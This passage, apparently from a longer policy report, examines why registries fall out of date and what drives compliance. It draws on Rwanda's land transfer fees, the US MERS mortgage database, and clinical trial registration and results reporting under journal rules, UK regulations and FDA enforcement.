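Rwanda is a harder test of the idea that legal effect is enough, because its law gives owners a strong formal reason to register. Under the 2013 land law, people who acquire land must register the transaction for their rights to be upheld, according to *Study on Access to the Land Tenure Administration System in Rwanda* (Biraro, Khan and colleagues, 2015). Yet landowners had earlier shown little interest even in proof of ownership. A 2012 survey found that only about one in eight had collected the title document that the campaign had prepared, Schreiber reports in a case study of the registry.

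Ali, Deininger and Duponchel (2016) found that in 2014/15, owners in Rwanda registered sales of 5.6% of residential parcels in Kigali, the capital, but only 0.1% of farm parcels in the rest of the country. To find out whether farmers rarely sold land or rarely registered the sales, Ali and several co-authors surveyed 100 rural villages in 2018. According to Deininger and Goyal's summary, 5.3% of rural parcels were changing hands every year, so most of the deals were informal. If none of these deals had reached the registry and the rate held steady, only 58% of rural entries would still be current after ten years.

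The survey also points to a reason. Rwanda charged a flat fee for a transfer, which came to 0.64% of the value of the median urban parcel in Kigali and 22.6% of the value of the median rural one. Among people who had not registered a transaction, 83% blamed high fees, and they said they would pay between 2% and 4% of the property's value. (In African countries generally, transferring a registered parcel costs an average of 7% of its value, so many registries may be charging more than rural owners would pay.)

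Survey respondents often blame fees. Kigali also has a busier land market than the villages, and its residents live closer to banks and offices. Deininger and Goyal also mention Rwanda's restrictions on dividing land, which may have kept some sales off the register whatever the fee. Still, the same national registry worked much better where the fee was small relative to the land's value.

Rwanda also posted land managers to local offices and ran publicity campaigns. *Improving sustainability of land administration through decentralized service provision* (Ali, Deininger and Duponchel, 2016) reports an April 2016 survey of all the managers, which suggested that they were fully functional but could have benefited from more training and office equipment. Ali and colleagues concluded from the registry data that local services and information campaigns reduced informal transfers but did not eliminate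 them.

### Rwanda cuts the fee

In November 2023 Rwanda abolished the transfer fee on sales of plots worth up to 5 million Rwandan francs. The flat fee had been 30,000 francs, even on rural plots that might sell for 50,000, according to the news site allAfrica. The government then waived the fee for gifts and inheritances of any value. Larger sales now carry a tax of 2% or 2.5% on the part of the price above 5 million.

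The head of the National Land Authority told parliament that by May 2024 owners had registered 324,000 parcels under the new terms and demand for land services had tripled, allAfrica reported. This is encouraging, but it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the fee, because the authority ran an awareness campaign at the same time and there was no comparison group. Many applicants were also registering land they had bought earlier, which would raise the numbers only once.

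Filing has also become easier. In February 2025 the government put first registration and transfers by gift or inheritance on its online services platform, according to The New Times' *Ten new changes reshaping land use urban planning in Rwanda*.

Recent transaction volumes suggest that more changes are reaching the registry. Officials approved 730,887 land transactions in 2026 up to October 7, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). That equals 6% or 7% of the parcels registered in the original campaign, although the count includes plot divisions as well as sales. In Bugesera, a fast-growing district, annual transfers rose from 5,000 in 2018 to 30,000 in 2025, as allAfrica reported in June. Neither figure measures the share of deals that remains informal, because Rwandans may simply be trading more land. Repeating the 2018 village survey would show whether that share has fallen.

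The extra transactions have exposed old mistakes. Since 2020 the authority has corrected 364,569 boundaries, many of them wrong from the start because banana plantations and forests hid the edges of plots in aerial images. Owners often discover these errors only when they try to sell, divide or build on the land. Keeping records current therefore also helps make them accurate, because the original errors stay in a parcel's record if its owner never returns to the registry.

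Low filing fees leave the registry with more work and less income. The authority says it has too few staff for the technical checks, and several districts had no private land notary until the government approved 99 more this year, as allAfrica reported in November. The authority has also had to send teams back to three eastern districts, where a six-month campaign registered 32,309 parcels that the first campaign had missed and corrected more than 43,000 boundaries, according to allAfrica. Ali and his co-authors had proposed making up for lower rural fees by keeping urban fees unchanged, and perhaps by charging banks to register mortgages.

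### American lenders and MERS

Entries also go stale for reasons other than poverty. In the 1990s the American mortgage industry set up Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems, or MERS. County land records listed MERS as the holder of a mortgage on the lender's behalf. When one MERS member sold the loan to another, they logged the sale in MERS's private database and left the county record unchanged. A loan could pass through several owners without anyone paying another recording fee.

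Although that fee was tiny next to the value of a mortgage, lenders avoided it because they got almost nothing for paying it. The original county entry already protected the mortgage against later claims on the house, whoever owned the loan. In the earlier model, B for the update was close to zero, so even a small C was too much when multiplied by millions of loans.

When foreclosures surged after 2007, borrowers and judges began to ask who owned particular loans. The county records named only MERS, and the owner shown in its database often did not match the company trying to foreclose. Ownership of a loan did not depend on what the database recorded, so members had little to lose by leaving an entry out of date. Courts disagreed about whether MERS could foreclose in its own name. In 2011 federal banking regulators ordered MERS to strengthen its oversight and internal controls.

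MERS had professional users and cheap electronic filing, which Rwanda's villages lacked. Its entries still became inaccurate because a deal took effect whether or not anyone entered it in the system.

### Lenders and automatic updates

Lenders keep a register current when they need to rely on it. In England, a buyer with a mortgage can hardly avoid registering, because the bank insists on it. Rwanda's banks also use its register, which supported $2.6 billion of mortgage lending by 2015. Deininger and Goyal note that a complete register made it much easier for banks to check for rival claims. But there were only about 50,000 loans, in a country with more than ten million parcels. In Buenos Aires, titles barely improved families' access to mortgages. Most owners in both places would never deal with a lender who might notice an outdated entry.

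A government can instead make the update part of a process that people already go through. Lesotho simplified its registration procedures and linked its register to its land maps before running a first-registration campaign from 2010 to 2013. In *Using Registry Data to Assess Gender Differentiated Land and Credit Market Effects*, Deininger and Ali separated the effects of the reform from those of the campaign by dividing the area into 1,932 small blocks and following each from 2000 to 2019. In the medium term, the reform increased registered sales and mortgages by 4 to 10 times as much as the campaign did. Deininger and Goyal attribute this gap to differences in the parcels that the two programmes reached, so the gap might be smaller in a country with mostly rural land.

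Banning unregistered deals is riskier. Benin introduced a land code that prohibited the sale of untitled plots when few people had titles. Its registration programme had issued only about 5,000 of an expected 72,422 titles when it closed in 2013. Land conflicts increased over the following years, and Deininger and Goyal suggest the ban may have been the reason. England could make registration compulsory at sale because buyers there could already afford to get a title.

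Inheritance remains the hardest case because there is no sale, usually no new loan, and often nobody outside the family who cares what is in the register. Deininger and Goyal recommend linking land registers to records of people, companies, mortgages and court decisions, so that a change in one triggers a notice to update another. Rwanda has already linked its land register to its national identity system. A link to death records would let the registrar see that the listed owner has died and ask the family who owns the house now, though it could not settle which child inherits it.

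## Trial registration as a condition of publication

In 1997 the US Congress made registration a legal duty for a narrow group of drug trials. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only registered trials. The ClinicalTrials.gov records from 2005 are therefore close to a natural experiment on what happens when a valuable benefit is added to a legal duty to register.

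### The September 2005 deadline

The 1997 law applied to trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions, and only if the sponsor was testing the drug under an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000 to hold the entries. Five years later, *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005), a paper by three of the library's staff, still described industry's compliance as "improving but imperfect".

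The editors' rule came from the ICMJE, whose policy on missing fields came up earlier. Researchers who began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to register their trials before the first patient joined. Those with trials already under way had until 13 September. According to *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007), the rule bound only the committee's own journals, which numbered 12 in 2007, but scores of others adopted it.

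Zarin and colleagues compared the registry on 20 May and 11 October 2005. It grew from 13,153 records to 22,714, or by 73%, and much of the increase came in the weeks around 13 September. The number of organisations supplying records almost tripled, from 667 to 1,969. Growth was very uneven among the trials that tested a treatment:

| Who registered | 20 May | 11 October | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
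| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | 1.1 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | 2.3 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | 17.7 |

Federal agencies were already registering their trials in large numbers. Universities, where careers depend on publication, had registered almost nothing.

### Was it the editors?

A before-and-after comparison has no control group, and others besides the editors were pressing for registration. The public had recently learned of undisclosed safety problems with the antidepressant Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx. Members of Congress had introduced bills for a wider legal duty, and drug industry associations had issued a joint position on disclosure in January 2005. Any of these could have increased registration that year.

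But the timing of the spike and the kinds of trials added are hard to explain without the editors' requirement. Only 4% of companies' trials on the registry in May fell outside the FDA applications covered by the 1997 law, compared with 45% of the trials companies added between then and October. More than half of the trials added by universities and similar bodies took place outside the United States, where a bill in Congress gave researchers little reason to register them.

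The 73% increase is a poor guide to the lasting effect, because the September deadline brought in a backlog of trials that had started earlier. Later growth is better evidence. Laine and colleagues reported that by April 2007 the registry held over 40,000 trials and was gaining more than 200 a week. That is over 10,000 a year, compared with 13,153 in roughly the first five years.

Without a count of all the trials under way, we can't determine precisely from these figures what share was registered. The figures also don't show that a condition of publication always works better than a legal duty. The law was narrower than the editors' rule, and an equally broad law with real penalties might have worked as well.

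### Vague names and blank fields

Zarin and colleagues also looked at what the entries contained. The law required sponsors to fill in the name of the treatment but did not specify how informative the name had to be. Some companies entered "investigational drug" or something similar. Between May and October, the share of companies' drug and vaccine trials with such an entry fell from 10% to 2%. Four companies accounted for all of them:

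| Company | Vague names, 20 May | Vague names, 11 October |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | 120 of 132 | 1 of 184 |
| GlaxoSmithKline | 53 of 104 | 48 of 232 |
| Pfizer | 22 of 75 | 32 of 299 |
| Lilly | 3 of 96 | 3 of 232 |
| All other companies | 0 of 1,619 | 0 of 3,468 |

New records, most of which named the drug, account for about five of those eight percentage points. They would have lowered the share to about 5% even if no company had corrected an old entry. Corrections to 129 old records, mostly Merck's, account for the rest. The search was also lenient, since it counted a company's serial number as a name and would have missed an entry that just read "antibiotic".

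The results were worse for the primary outcome, the main measurement used to judge a trial's treatment, such as deaths within 180 days. The editors required this field, but the registry left it optional for companies. Companies left it blank in 637 (24%) of the 2,670 trials they registered between the two dates. Novartis left it blank in 231 of its 239 records, more than a third of all the blanks, while Pfizer did so in 3 of 224.

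Even when companies filled in the outcome field, the entry was often of little use. Zarin and colleagues graded 657 entries from the ten largest drug companies and found that 31% stated both what the researchers would measure and when, while 17% were as vague as "clinical response". These companies had filled in the field for only about two-thirds of their new trials, so roughly one new record in five gave both the measure and the timing.

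The editors had declared that such entries would not count, but they would see an entry only when a paper arrived, possibly years later. The registry's staff saw every entry immediately and could reject one that left a mandatory field blank, but this field was optional. Some companies also wanted to disclose little, objecting that naming the drug and the outcome in advance would give away commercial secrets.

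### Why the date and the outcome matter

Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten different things, and each has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. If the ten results are independent, the chance that at least one looks like a success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40%. A researcher who can choose the primary outcome after seeing the data can therefore report a success in two out of five such trials. If the researcher has to name one outcome in advance, the chance goes back to 5%.

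Outcome switching is a change in what a trial claims to have set out to measure. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a 2026 review, explains that researchers may drop a registered primary outcome, swap it with a secondary outcome, change when they measure it, or add a new primary outcome. A change can have a good scientific reason, but readers can judge that reason only if they know about the change.

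Late registration, after the first patient has joined, makes outcome switching harder to detect. Researchers who register after looking at their results can enter the outcome that gave a favorable result, and the article will then match the registry.

### The journals that adopted the rule

*Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* (Huić, Marušić and Marušić, 2011) examined nine registry fields for each of 152 randomised trials published between September 2005 and April 2008 in ICMJE journals, the journals that had made the rule. At first registration, the primary outcome was missing from its field in 39% of the trials. In four-fifths of those cases the information was elsewhere in the record, so a person reading the whole entry could find it but a search of that field would miss it.

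ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of each record, so Huić and colleagues could also see what researchers had changed. Of the 123 trials whose entries had changed before publication, 21 (17%) had substantive changes to the primary outcome. In 20 of these, the researchers had added an outcome. Some may only have been filling in a blank field, which improves a record, so the 17% may overstate how often researchers switched outcomes. When Huić and colleagues compared the registry with the articles, the primary outcome differed in 39% of the trials.

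The study also found that researchers who registered before recruiting patients were far more likely to make major changes to their entries than those who registered afterwards (65% of trials against 9%). This is probably because early registration exposes changes that a late registrant can make in private before filing anything, not because it encourages people to change their minds. A registry that records more changes may therefore be more informative.

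Most of these trials had begun before the rule took effect, so the rule allowed them to register late. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* (Gopal, Wallach and colleagues, 2018) examined 486 trials that had all started after the rule took effect. Ten leading American specialty journals, all of which endorsed registration, had published them from 2010 to 2015. Even so, 47 of the trials (10%) were not on any registry. Researchers had registered 23% of the rest late, even with a 30-day grace period, and the median delay was eight months. In 15% of the registered trials, they had registered so late that they could already have seen primary outcome data from the first patients. Only one of the 99 articles on late-registered trials mentioned the delay.

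The share of trials that were unregistered varied widely between journals. *Annals of Neurology* published 16 unregistered trials out of 37, while two cancer and blood journals published none. Unregistered trials also reported favourable results more often (89%, against 64% of registered trials), as one would expect if some researchers chose their outcomes after the trial, although researchers may also be less likely to register weaker trials.

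Among trials that named a primary outcome in the article, 26% had named a different one in their first registry entry, and another 13% had registered an outcome too vague to compare. Trials registered late were no more likely than others to show a mismatch, but this is weak reassurance because someone who registers late can enter the outcome they plan to publish.

Gopal and colleagues also found that the law still mattered. Researchers were late to register 18% of trials of drugs, devices and biological products, compared with 44% of trials of other treatments, such as surgery or behavioural therapy, which American law doesn't cover. The journals' rule covered both groups. Companies fund more of the drug trials and have staff to handle registration, so the legal duty may explain only part of the gap.

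### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Twenty years after the deadline, late registration is still common. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* (Vuković and Pranić, 2025) found that researchers registered 28.7% of 258 trials late, with no improvement between 2009 and 2020. But *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) found that timely registration rose from 52% of trials that finished collecting their main data in 2014 to 71% of those that finished in 2017. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026), which reviewed trials of exercise after knee replacement, found that researchers had registered only 13 of 94 trials in advance. Just 4 of the 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched an unaltered registered one.

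Estimates of outcome switching range widely, partly because researchers compare different versions of the registry entry. The 2025 study *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* shows how much this matters:

| Study | Trials | What the researchers compared | Primary outcome differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huić and colleagues | 152 | Last registry version and article | 39% |
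| Gopal and colleagues | 413 | First registry version and article | 26% |
| Vuković and Pranić | 258 | Latest registry version and article | 23% |
| *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* | 122 | Last registry version and article | 7% |
| The same COVID-19 trials | 122 | First and last registry versions | 71% |

A reader who checked only the latest registry entry for a COVID-19 trial would usually have found that it matched the article, because researchers had made most of the changes earlier, in the registry itself. Many of these changes may have been sensible responses to a new disease, but they are visible only in the archived versions of the entry.

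A mismatch between a trial's registry entry and its published article isn't necessarily a sign of dishonesty. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (Jerčić Martinić-Cezar, Pranić and colleagues, 2026) found differences in most of the 45 trials it examined, but cautions that its method can't separate selective reporting from legitimate changes to the plan, editing by journals or slow updating of the registry.

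### Rejected by one journal, accepted by another

The *BMJ* is one of the journals that look for late registration. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials submitted there between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Most had been registered late, by a median of 193 days, and 23 had not been registered at all. Journals eventually published 155 of them (88%). One appeared in the *BMJ*, whose editors accepted the authors' explanation for a delay of a few days, and about 95 appeared in other journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only 15% of the published articles disclosed that registration had been late or missing.

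So a journal that enforces the rule mostly delays publication. The median time between submission to the *BMJ* and publication was 12 months, and some of that would have passed anyway, because the *BMJ* also rejects trials for other reasons. In the earlier model, q was the chance that someone who makes a false entry loses the benefit. Here the benefit is publication in any journal, and hundreds of editors can grant it, so q stays low unless nearly all of them check. An editor who checks may lose a good paper to a rival, which is one reason Gopal and colleagues give for journals relaxing their own rules. The ICMJE has no system for finding out which journals comply, and in April 2025 it stopped publishing its list of journals that claimed to, because of concerns about accuracy.

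Asking the authors does not solve the problem. From 2021 the *BMJ*'s submission form included an optional question about whether the trial was registered in advance. Of 72 authors who answered it after registering late, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood, since American law allows a delay of a few weeks and the editors allow none, but the median delay was six months, so this can't explain most of the wrong answers.

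Dates in the registry are not always reliable either. Blanco and colleagues took the start date from the manuscript because researchers sometimes change it in the registry to make a late registration look timely. The 2025 study *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* found two COVID-19 trials whose start dates had been changed in this way. Earlier versions of the records showed the changes.

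### Funders, ethics committees and reviewers who check

Compliance with registration rules seems much higher where one body controls the benefit and follows up. Since 2017 the Medical Research Council (MRC), a British public funder, has required the researchers it funds to register trials in the British registry ISRCTN or, for global trials, in another registry that the World Health Organization recognises. At first it only asked, and 56% of trials complied. From February 2020 it could suspend funding for trials that had not complied within a year of starting, and compliance rose to 98% (49 of 50 trials), according to the audit by MRC (2025).

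The funder never had to suspend anyone's funding. Staff sent repeated reminders, then told three researchers that suspension letters were being drafted. All three registered their trials before the letters went out. The one trial that escaped the requirement had finished years before a delayed audit found it, so there was no funding left to suspend.

This is another before-and-after comparison with small numbers. All 141 trials in the full audit were on some public registry, so the threat moved researchers to the required registry but did not bring unregistered trials into public view. It had less effect on when researchers registered. They had registered 79% of the 42 later ISRCTN trials before recruitment began.

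British ethics committees are in an even stronger position, because researchers need a favourable opinion from them before starting a trial. This requirement also gives the Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees the committees, a list of the trials that ought to be registered. The American registry had no such list in 2005. According to the HRA's *clinical trial registration report 2024*, staff use the list to contact researchers who have not supplied a registration number 12 months after approval, and the HRA then publishes the titles and sponsors of the trials that are still missing. The HRA's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026) reports that 94% of the 1,346 trials approved in 2024 were on a registry or in the process of joining one. For trials of medicines, the figure was 98%. These figures do not show how many researchers registered on time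 or described their outcomes properly.

Checking whether a manuscript matches its registration takes a person who reads both. *Discrepancy review*, a small 2022 pilot, supplied two journals with reviewers whose only task was to make this comparison. The reviewers checked 21 manuscripts, and the authors acted on most of their comments. The pilot had no comparison group, but the reviewers raised the problems before publication, when the authors still needed the editor's approval.

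### Registration becomes a legal duty in the UK

Since 28 April 2026, British law has required sponsors to register trials of medicines. Under *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a sponsor must register by the date it recruits the first participant or within 90 days of the trial's approval, whichever comes first. Failure to do so is an offence. A sponsor can obtain approval for a trial that is not yet on any registry, so registration is not a condition of approval.

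*Clinical trials regulations* (Collett, 2026) explains that the medicines regulator can refuse to approve a sponsor's new trials if the sponsor has failed to register earlier ones and has not corrected this. For a drug company with several products in development, a refusal could cost far more than a fine. The threat is weaker for a university team that runs a single trial.

Since 98% of medicine trials were already being registered, the law can't increase coverage much, but it could have more effect on timing. The old ethics condition allowed registration up to six weeks after the first participant joined, and the new law removes that allowance. Sponsors must also report the date of the first British recruitment to the authorities, according to HRA's *registering a clinical trial*, so officials can compare it with the registration date. For trials that do not involve medicines, registration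 remains a condition of the ethics opinion, and failing to register is not a criminal offence. The HRA has ended the six-week allowance for these trials too, according to its *Research transparency requirements for non-CTIMP clinical trials*.

The regulations do not require the outcome in a journal article to match the registered one. They also let sponsors ask to postpone full registration until 30 months after the trial ends, for example to protect commercial secrets, with extensions up to a total of ten years. Early safety trials can get the first postponement automatically if the sponsor registers basic details, such as the trial's name and who is running it. During that time readers may have an article but no public record of the original plan. The ethics committee will still have the full plan, because sponsors must submit it to get approval, and the regulations allow the authorities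 to publish information from that application.

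## Reporting trial results under a threat of fines

Researchers register a trial at the start, when they still need a journal to publish it. Results are due after the trial ends, and the journals' registration rule doesn't cover them. For most American trials of drugs and devices, a federal law requires researchers to post results and allows fines of more than $10,000 a day if they don't. By July 2026 the FDA had not imposed any. Results reporting is therefore a good test of what a legal duty achieves when registrants gain little by filing and no one is fined for failing to file.

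### What the law requires

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 expanded the existing duty to register trials and added a duty to report their results. For ten years people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A regulation known as the Final Rule settled most of these disputes in January 2017, and the first results under the rule were due a year later.

The duty applies to trials that have some connection with the United States and test a drug, biological product or medical device regulated by the FDA. It excludes the earliest drug trials (phase 1), feasibility studies of devices, and studies that only observe patients. Most of the 500,000 or more studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside it, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Each covered trial has one responsible party, usually its sponsor, the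 organisation that started and controls the trial.

The sponsor must submit results within one year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome from the last participant. It can certify a delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product, or ask for an extension for good cause. *Clinical trial registration and reporting* (Mayo-Wilson, Heyward and colleagues, 2018) lists what the results must contain, including the primary and secondary outcomes, all deaths and all serious adverse events. Sponsors must also supply the trial's full plan and its statistical analysis plan.

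Staff at the National Library of Medicine review each submission before they accept it, often over several rounds. A sponsor that has entered its results can therefore still be in breach. The Canadian company Duchesnay entered results in June 2022 for a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant teenagers, but never completed the submission. In March 2026 the FDA told the company in a letter that these preliminary steps did not meet the reporting requirement.

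That letter was a Pre-Notice, which starts a slow escalation:

1. The FDA sends a Pre-Notice and looks at the trial again after 30 days.
2. If the results are still missing, it can issue a public Notice of Noncompliance, a formal finding that the sponsor broke the law.
3. It can then seek a penalty of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. If the sponsor has not reported within 30 days of the Notice, it can add up to $10,000 for each further day.

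Inflation adjustments had raised the maximum daily fine to $14,724 by 2025, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of American academic centres. The FDA can also seek an injunction or criminal prosecution in court, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, can withhold grants.

### How many sponsors comply

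DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and applied the Final Rule's criteria to every entry. By September 2019, 4,209 trials were due to have reported results. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% of them on time and for 63.8% either on time or late, leaving 1,523 with none. The share reported on time had stopped rising more than a year earlier.

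Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other private bodies, after adjustment for differences between the trials. US government agencies had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%, but they sponsored only 194 of the trials.

The FDA announced in April 2026 that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the reporting duty had no results on the registry. On 30 March it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

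| Date | Source | Trials due | Reported on time | Reported at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| January 2021 | DeVito and Goldacre, in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007* | 8,863 | 39.5% | 68.8% |
| April 2025 | FDAAA TrialsTracker, a public website | 25,691 | Not given | 78% |
| April 2026 | FDA | Not given | Not given | 70.4% |

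The FDA's 29.6% is the share of trials that never reported, so its 2019 counterpart is 36.2%, not the 40.9% that reported on time. Even that comparison is loose. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the FDA used an internal analysis and did not disclose the period or the mix of drugs and devices. The two counts may also cover different trials. In February 2020 a federal court extended the duty to report to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, and the researchers' count leaves those trials out.

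The figures in the last column would also tend to rise without any change in behaviour, because old trials have had more time to report late. Extra time does not raise the on-time share, which fell slightly between 2019 and 2021. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the source of the TrialsTracker figure, describes it as the share reported within a year. But the tracker's headline count appears to include late reports, so the 78% probably does not show that on-time reporting doubled.

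The FDA made its announcement before it could count the responses to its reminders. A count would be valuable because the FDA wrote to thousands of sponsors at once instead of a chosen few. But according to the data company Citeline, the reminders seem to have reached some sponsors with valid delays or with results still under review, so the count would include some responses that would have arrived anyway.

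### What happens when the FDA writes

Before 2026 the FDA wrote to very few sponsors. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used freedom of information requests to obtain all 58 Pre-Notice letters sent between 2013 and April 2021. Of these, 57 concerned missing results and one concerned a missing registration. More than 90% of the 57 recipients had reported their results by August 2021. The median time from letter to submission was 22 days, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS.

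These sponsors were not a random sample, and there was no control group. Perhaps the FDA happened to choose sponsors who were about to report. A rough calculation shows how far that could explain the result. Suppose, generously, that half of all overdue trials would report within a year with no letter. The share that would report within any given 22 days is then

1 − 0.5^(22/365) ≈ 0.04

or about 2 of the 57. If the FDA had picked sponsors who were reporting at five times that rate, the figure would be about 11. In fact, at least 52 recipients reported, and about half of them did so within 22 days, which makes 26. To produce that many without any letters, the recipients would have had to be clearing half of their overdue trials every 25 days, and few sponsors that quick would have been overdue for long. The letters almost certainly caused most of these reports, or at least brought them forward.

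Selection matters much more for predicting what would happen if the FDA wrote to everyone. In its reply to a petition from campaigners, the FDA (2024) explained that staff check confidential files before sending each letter to make sure that the law seems to apply. Most of the early letters went to companies, which probably want to stay on good terms with the agency that approves their products, and none went to a federal agency. A mass mailing would reach more researchers who have changed jobs and more firms that no longer exist. The FDA has closed some Pre-Notice cases without getting results because the company was defunct. On the other hand, the FDA gives priority to sponsors who often break the rules, and they may be harder to persuade than most.

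It is also unclear whether the letters worked as threats or as reminders. Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, examined 32 cases and found that formal Notices brought faster responses than Pre-Notices. This may be because a stronger threat works better, or because anyone who receives a Notice has already had a Pre-Notice and may have half-finished the work. RAPS reported that the 2026 reminders also warned of possible penalties, so they won't cleanly separate the effect of a threat from that of a reminder either.

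A Pre-Notice doesn't always work. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported in November that the FDA had sent further letters, apparently formal Notices, to Duchesnay and another company, Addex, in October. Duchesnay's letter came seven months after its Pre-Notice and more than four years after it had entered its results.

### What a late sponsor can expect to pay

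Wicks and Clissold (2026) counted 232 Pre-Notices up to April 2026 in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. By July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* page listed eight formal Notices and no fines.

| Action | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-Notices | 232 | 2013 to April 2026 |
| Notices of Noncompliance | 8, plus apparently 2 in October 2026 | Since 2021 |
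| Fines | 0 | To July 2026 |

These counts give a rough estimate of pF, the expected penalty in the earlier model. The tracker's April 2025 figures imply 5,652 trials without results. Set against eight Notices, that is about one Notice for every 700 trials. A sponsor that waits for a Notice and then reports within 30 days can owe only the single capped penalty, not the daily one. If inflation has raised that cap to $14,724 too, and if the FDA fined every sponsor that received a Notice, the expected penalty would be

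$14,724 ÷ 700 ≈ $21

for each unreported trial. Since the FDA has fined nobody, the actual average has been zero.

The daily fine can reach nearly $5.4 million a year for one trial, but it begins only after a sponsor has ignored a formal Notice for 30 days. A sponsor can avoid it completely by reporting when the Notice arrives, so raising the daily amount would do little to deter someone who plans to wait for a letter. (New York's fine of $1,000 a day for AI developers, by contrast, counts each day that a company fails to file.) Sending more letters would do much more. From May 2021 to April 2026, the FDA sent about 35 Pre-Notices a year, which works out to roughly a 1% chance of a letter each year for each of the 3,000 trials in its 2026 mailing.

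DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. That figure is a fair measure of how much power the FDA left unused. But if the FDA had sent thousands of Notices, it would probably have collected much less, because most sponsors would have reported before the daily fines began. Ramachandran and colleagues found that the recipients of the first three Notices all reported within a month.

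The FDA defended its caution in its reply to the petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, which had asked for at least 250 Pre-Notices a year and for fines on sponsors who ignored a Notice. The agency answered that to fine a sponsor it must prove a violation to an administrative law judge, whose decision the sponsor can appeal to a departmental board and then to a federal court. It also said that it has no software that can reliably identify the covered trials, and that its other enforcement work may do more for public health. It added that all five cases in which it had issued a Notice by December 2023 had been resolved, so none of them still called for a fine. Ramachandran and colleagues point out that Congress gave neither the FDA nor the NIH extra money for enforcement.

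These arguments explain the absence of fines better than they explain the shortage of letters, since the FDA calls Pre-Notices very effective. The FDA also says that more than 430 inspections of sponsors since 2017 found few violations, which is hard to reconcile with thousands of missing results unless the sponsors it inspects are unusually careful.

The NIH can make a stronger threat, because a university may care more about its next grant than about a capped fine. In 2022, government auditors found that the NIH had not ensured that all the trials it funded complied. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* reports that the NIH has since sent more than 300 letters to the institutions it funds. The British Medical Research Council took a similar approach, and its credible threat to funding was enough to make researchers register.

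About 40% of trials report on time and most report eventually, although the simple model predicts that almost nobody would report with an expected fine this small. Many sponsors evidently obey because the law requires it, or because their own institutions do. In the study of seven California universities, only 92 of the 1,091 trials fell under the legal duty, and just 2 of those were overdue trials for which one of the universities was responsible. Fewer than half of all 1,091 trials had results on the registry. Most of these trials ended before the Final Rule applied, so the contrast is suggestive at best, but the study notes that many universities monitor reporting where the law requires it and few do so otherwise.

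### Audits by outsiders

The FDA does not publish a running list of which sponsors comply, so researchers at Oxford built one. Their TrialsTracker website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* (Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science), lists individual overdue trials, ranks sponsors and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. The institute was updating it weekly in November 2026.

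An outsider can identify an apparent breach without seeing any private files because of an unusual legal rule. According to DeVito and colleagues, a sponsor is liable on the basis of its own registry entry, even if the entry is wrong or out of date. Suppose a trial was due to finish in March but ran until September, and the sponsor forgot to change the date. By the following April the results look overdue, and the sponsor cannot defend itself by saying that the date was wrong.

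The rule gives sponsors a reason to correct mistakes that make them look late, but not to correct a completion date that is too far in the future, since that makes a late trial look on time. Submitting false information is a separate offence, but somebody would have to discover it. DeVito and colleagues excluded trials from their audit when missing or inconsistent data made it unclear whether results were due, which was fair to sponsors but rewarded poor records. FDA staff still check beyond the registry entries before they send a letter.

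It is hard to tell how much the public audit has achieved. The share of trials reported on time did not improve between July 2018 and January 2021, while the audit was running, but it might have fallen without the audit. The audit has at least let campaigners, journalists and university managers see which trials have not reported results. The FDA has also moved towards publicity, putting all its past Pre-Notices online in December 2023.

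### Europe

Sponsors of drug trials in Europe must post a scientific summary of the results and a summary for lay readers, normally within a year of the trial's end. The regulators of 30 countries share the job of enforcing this, according to the campaign group TranspariMED.

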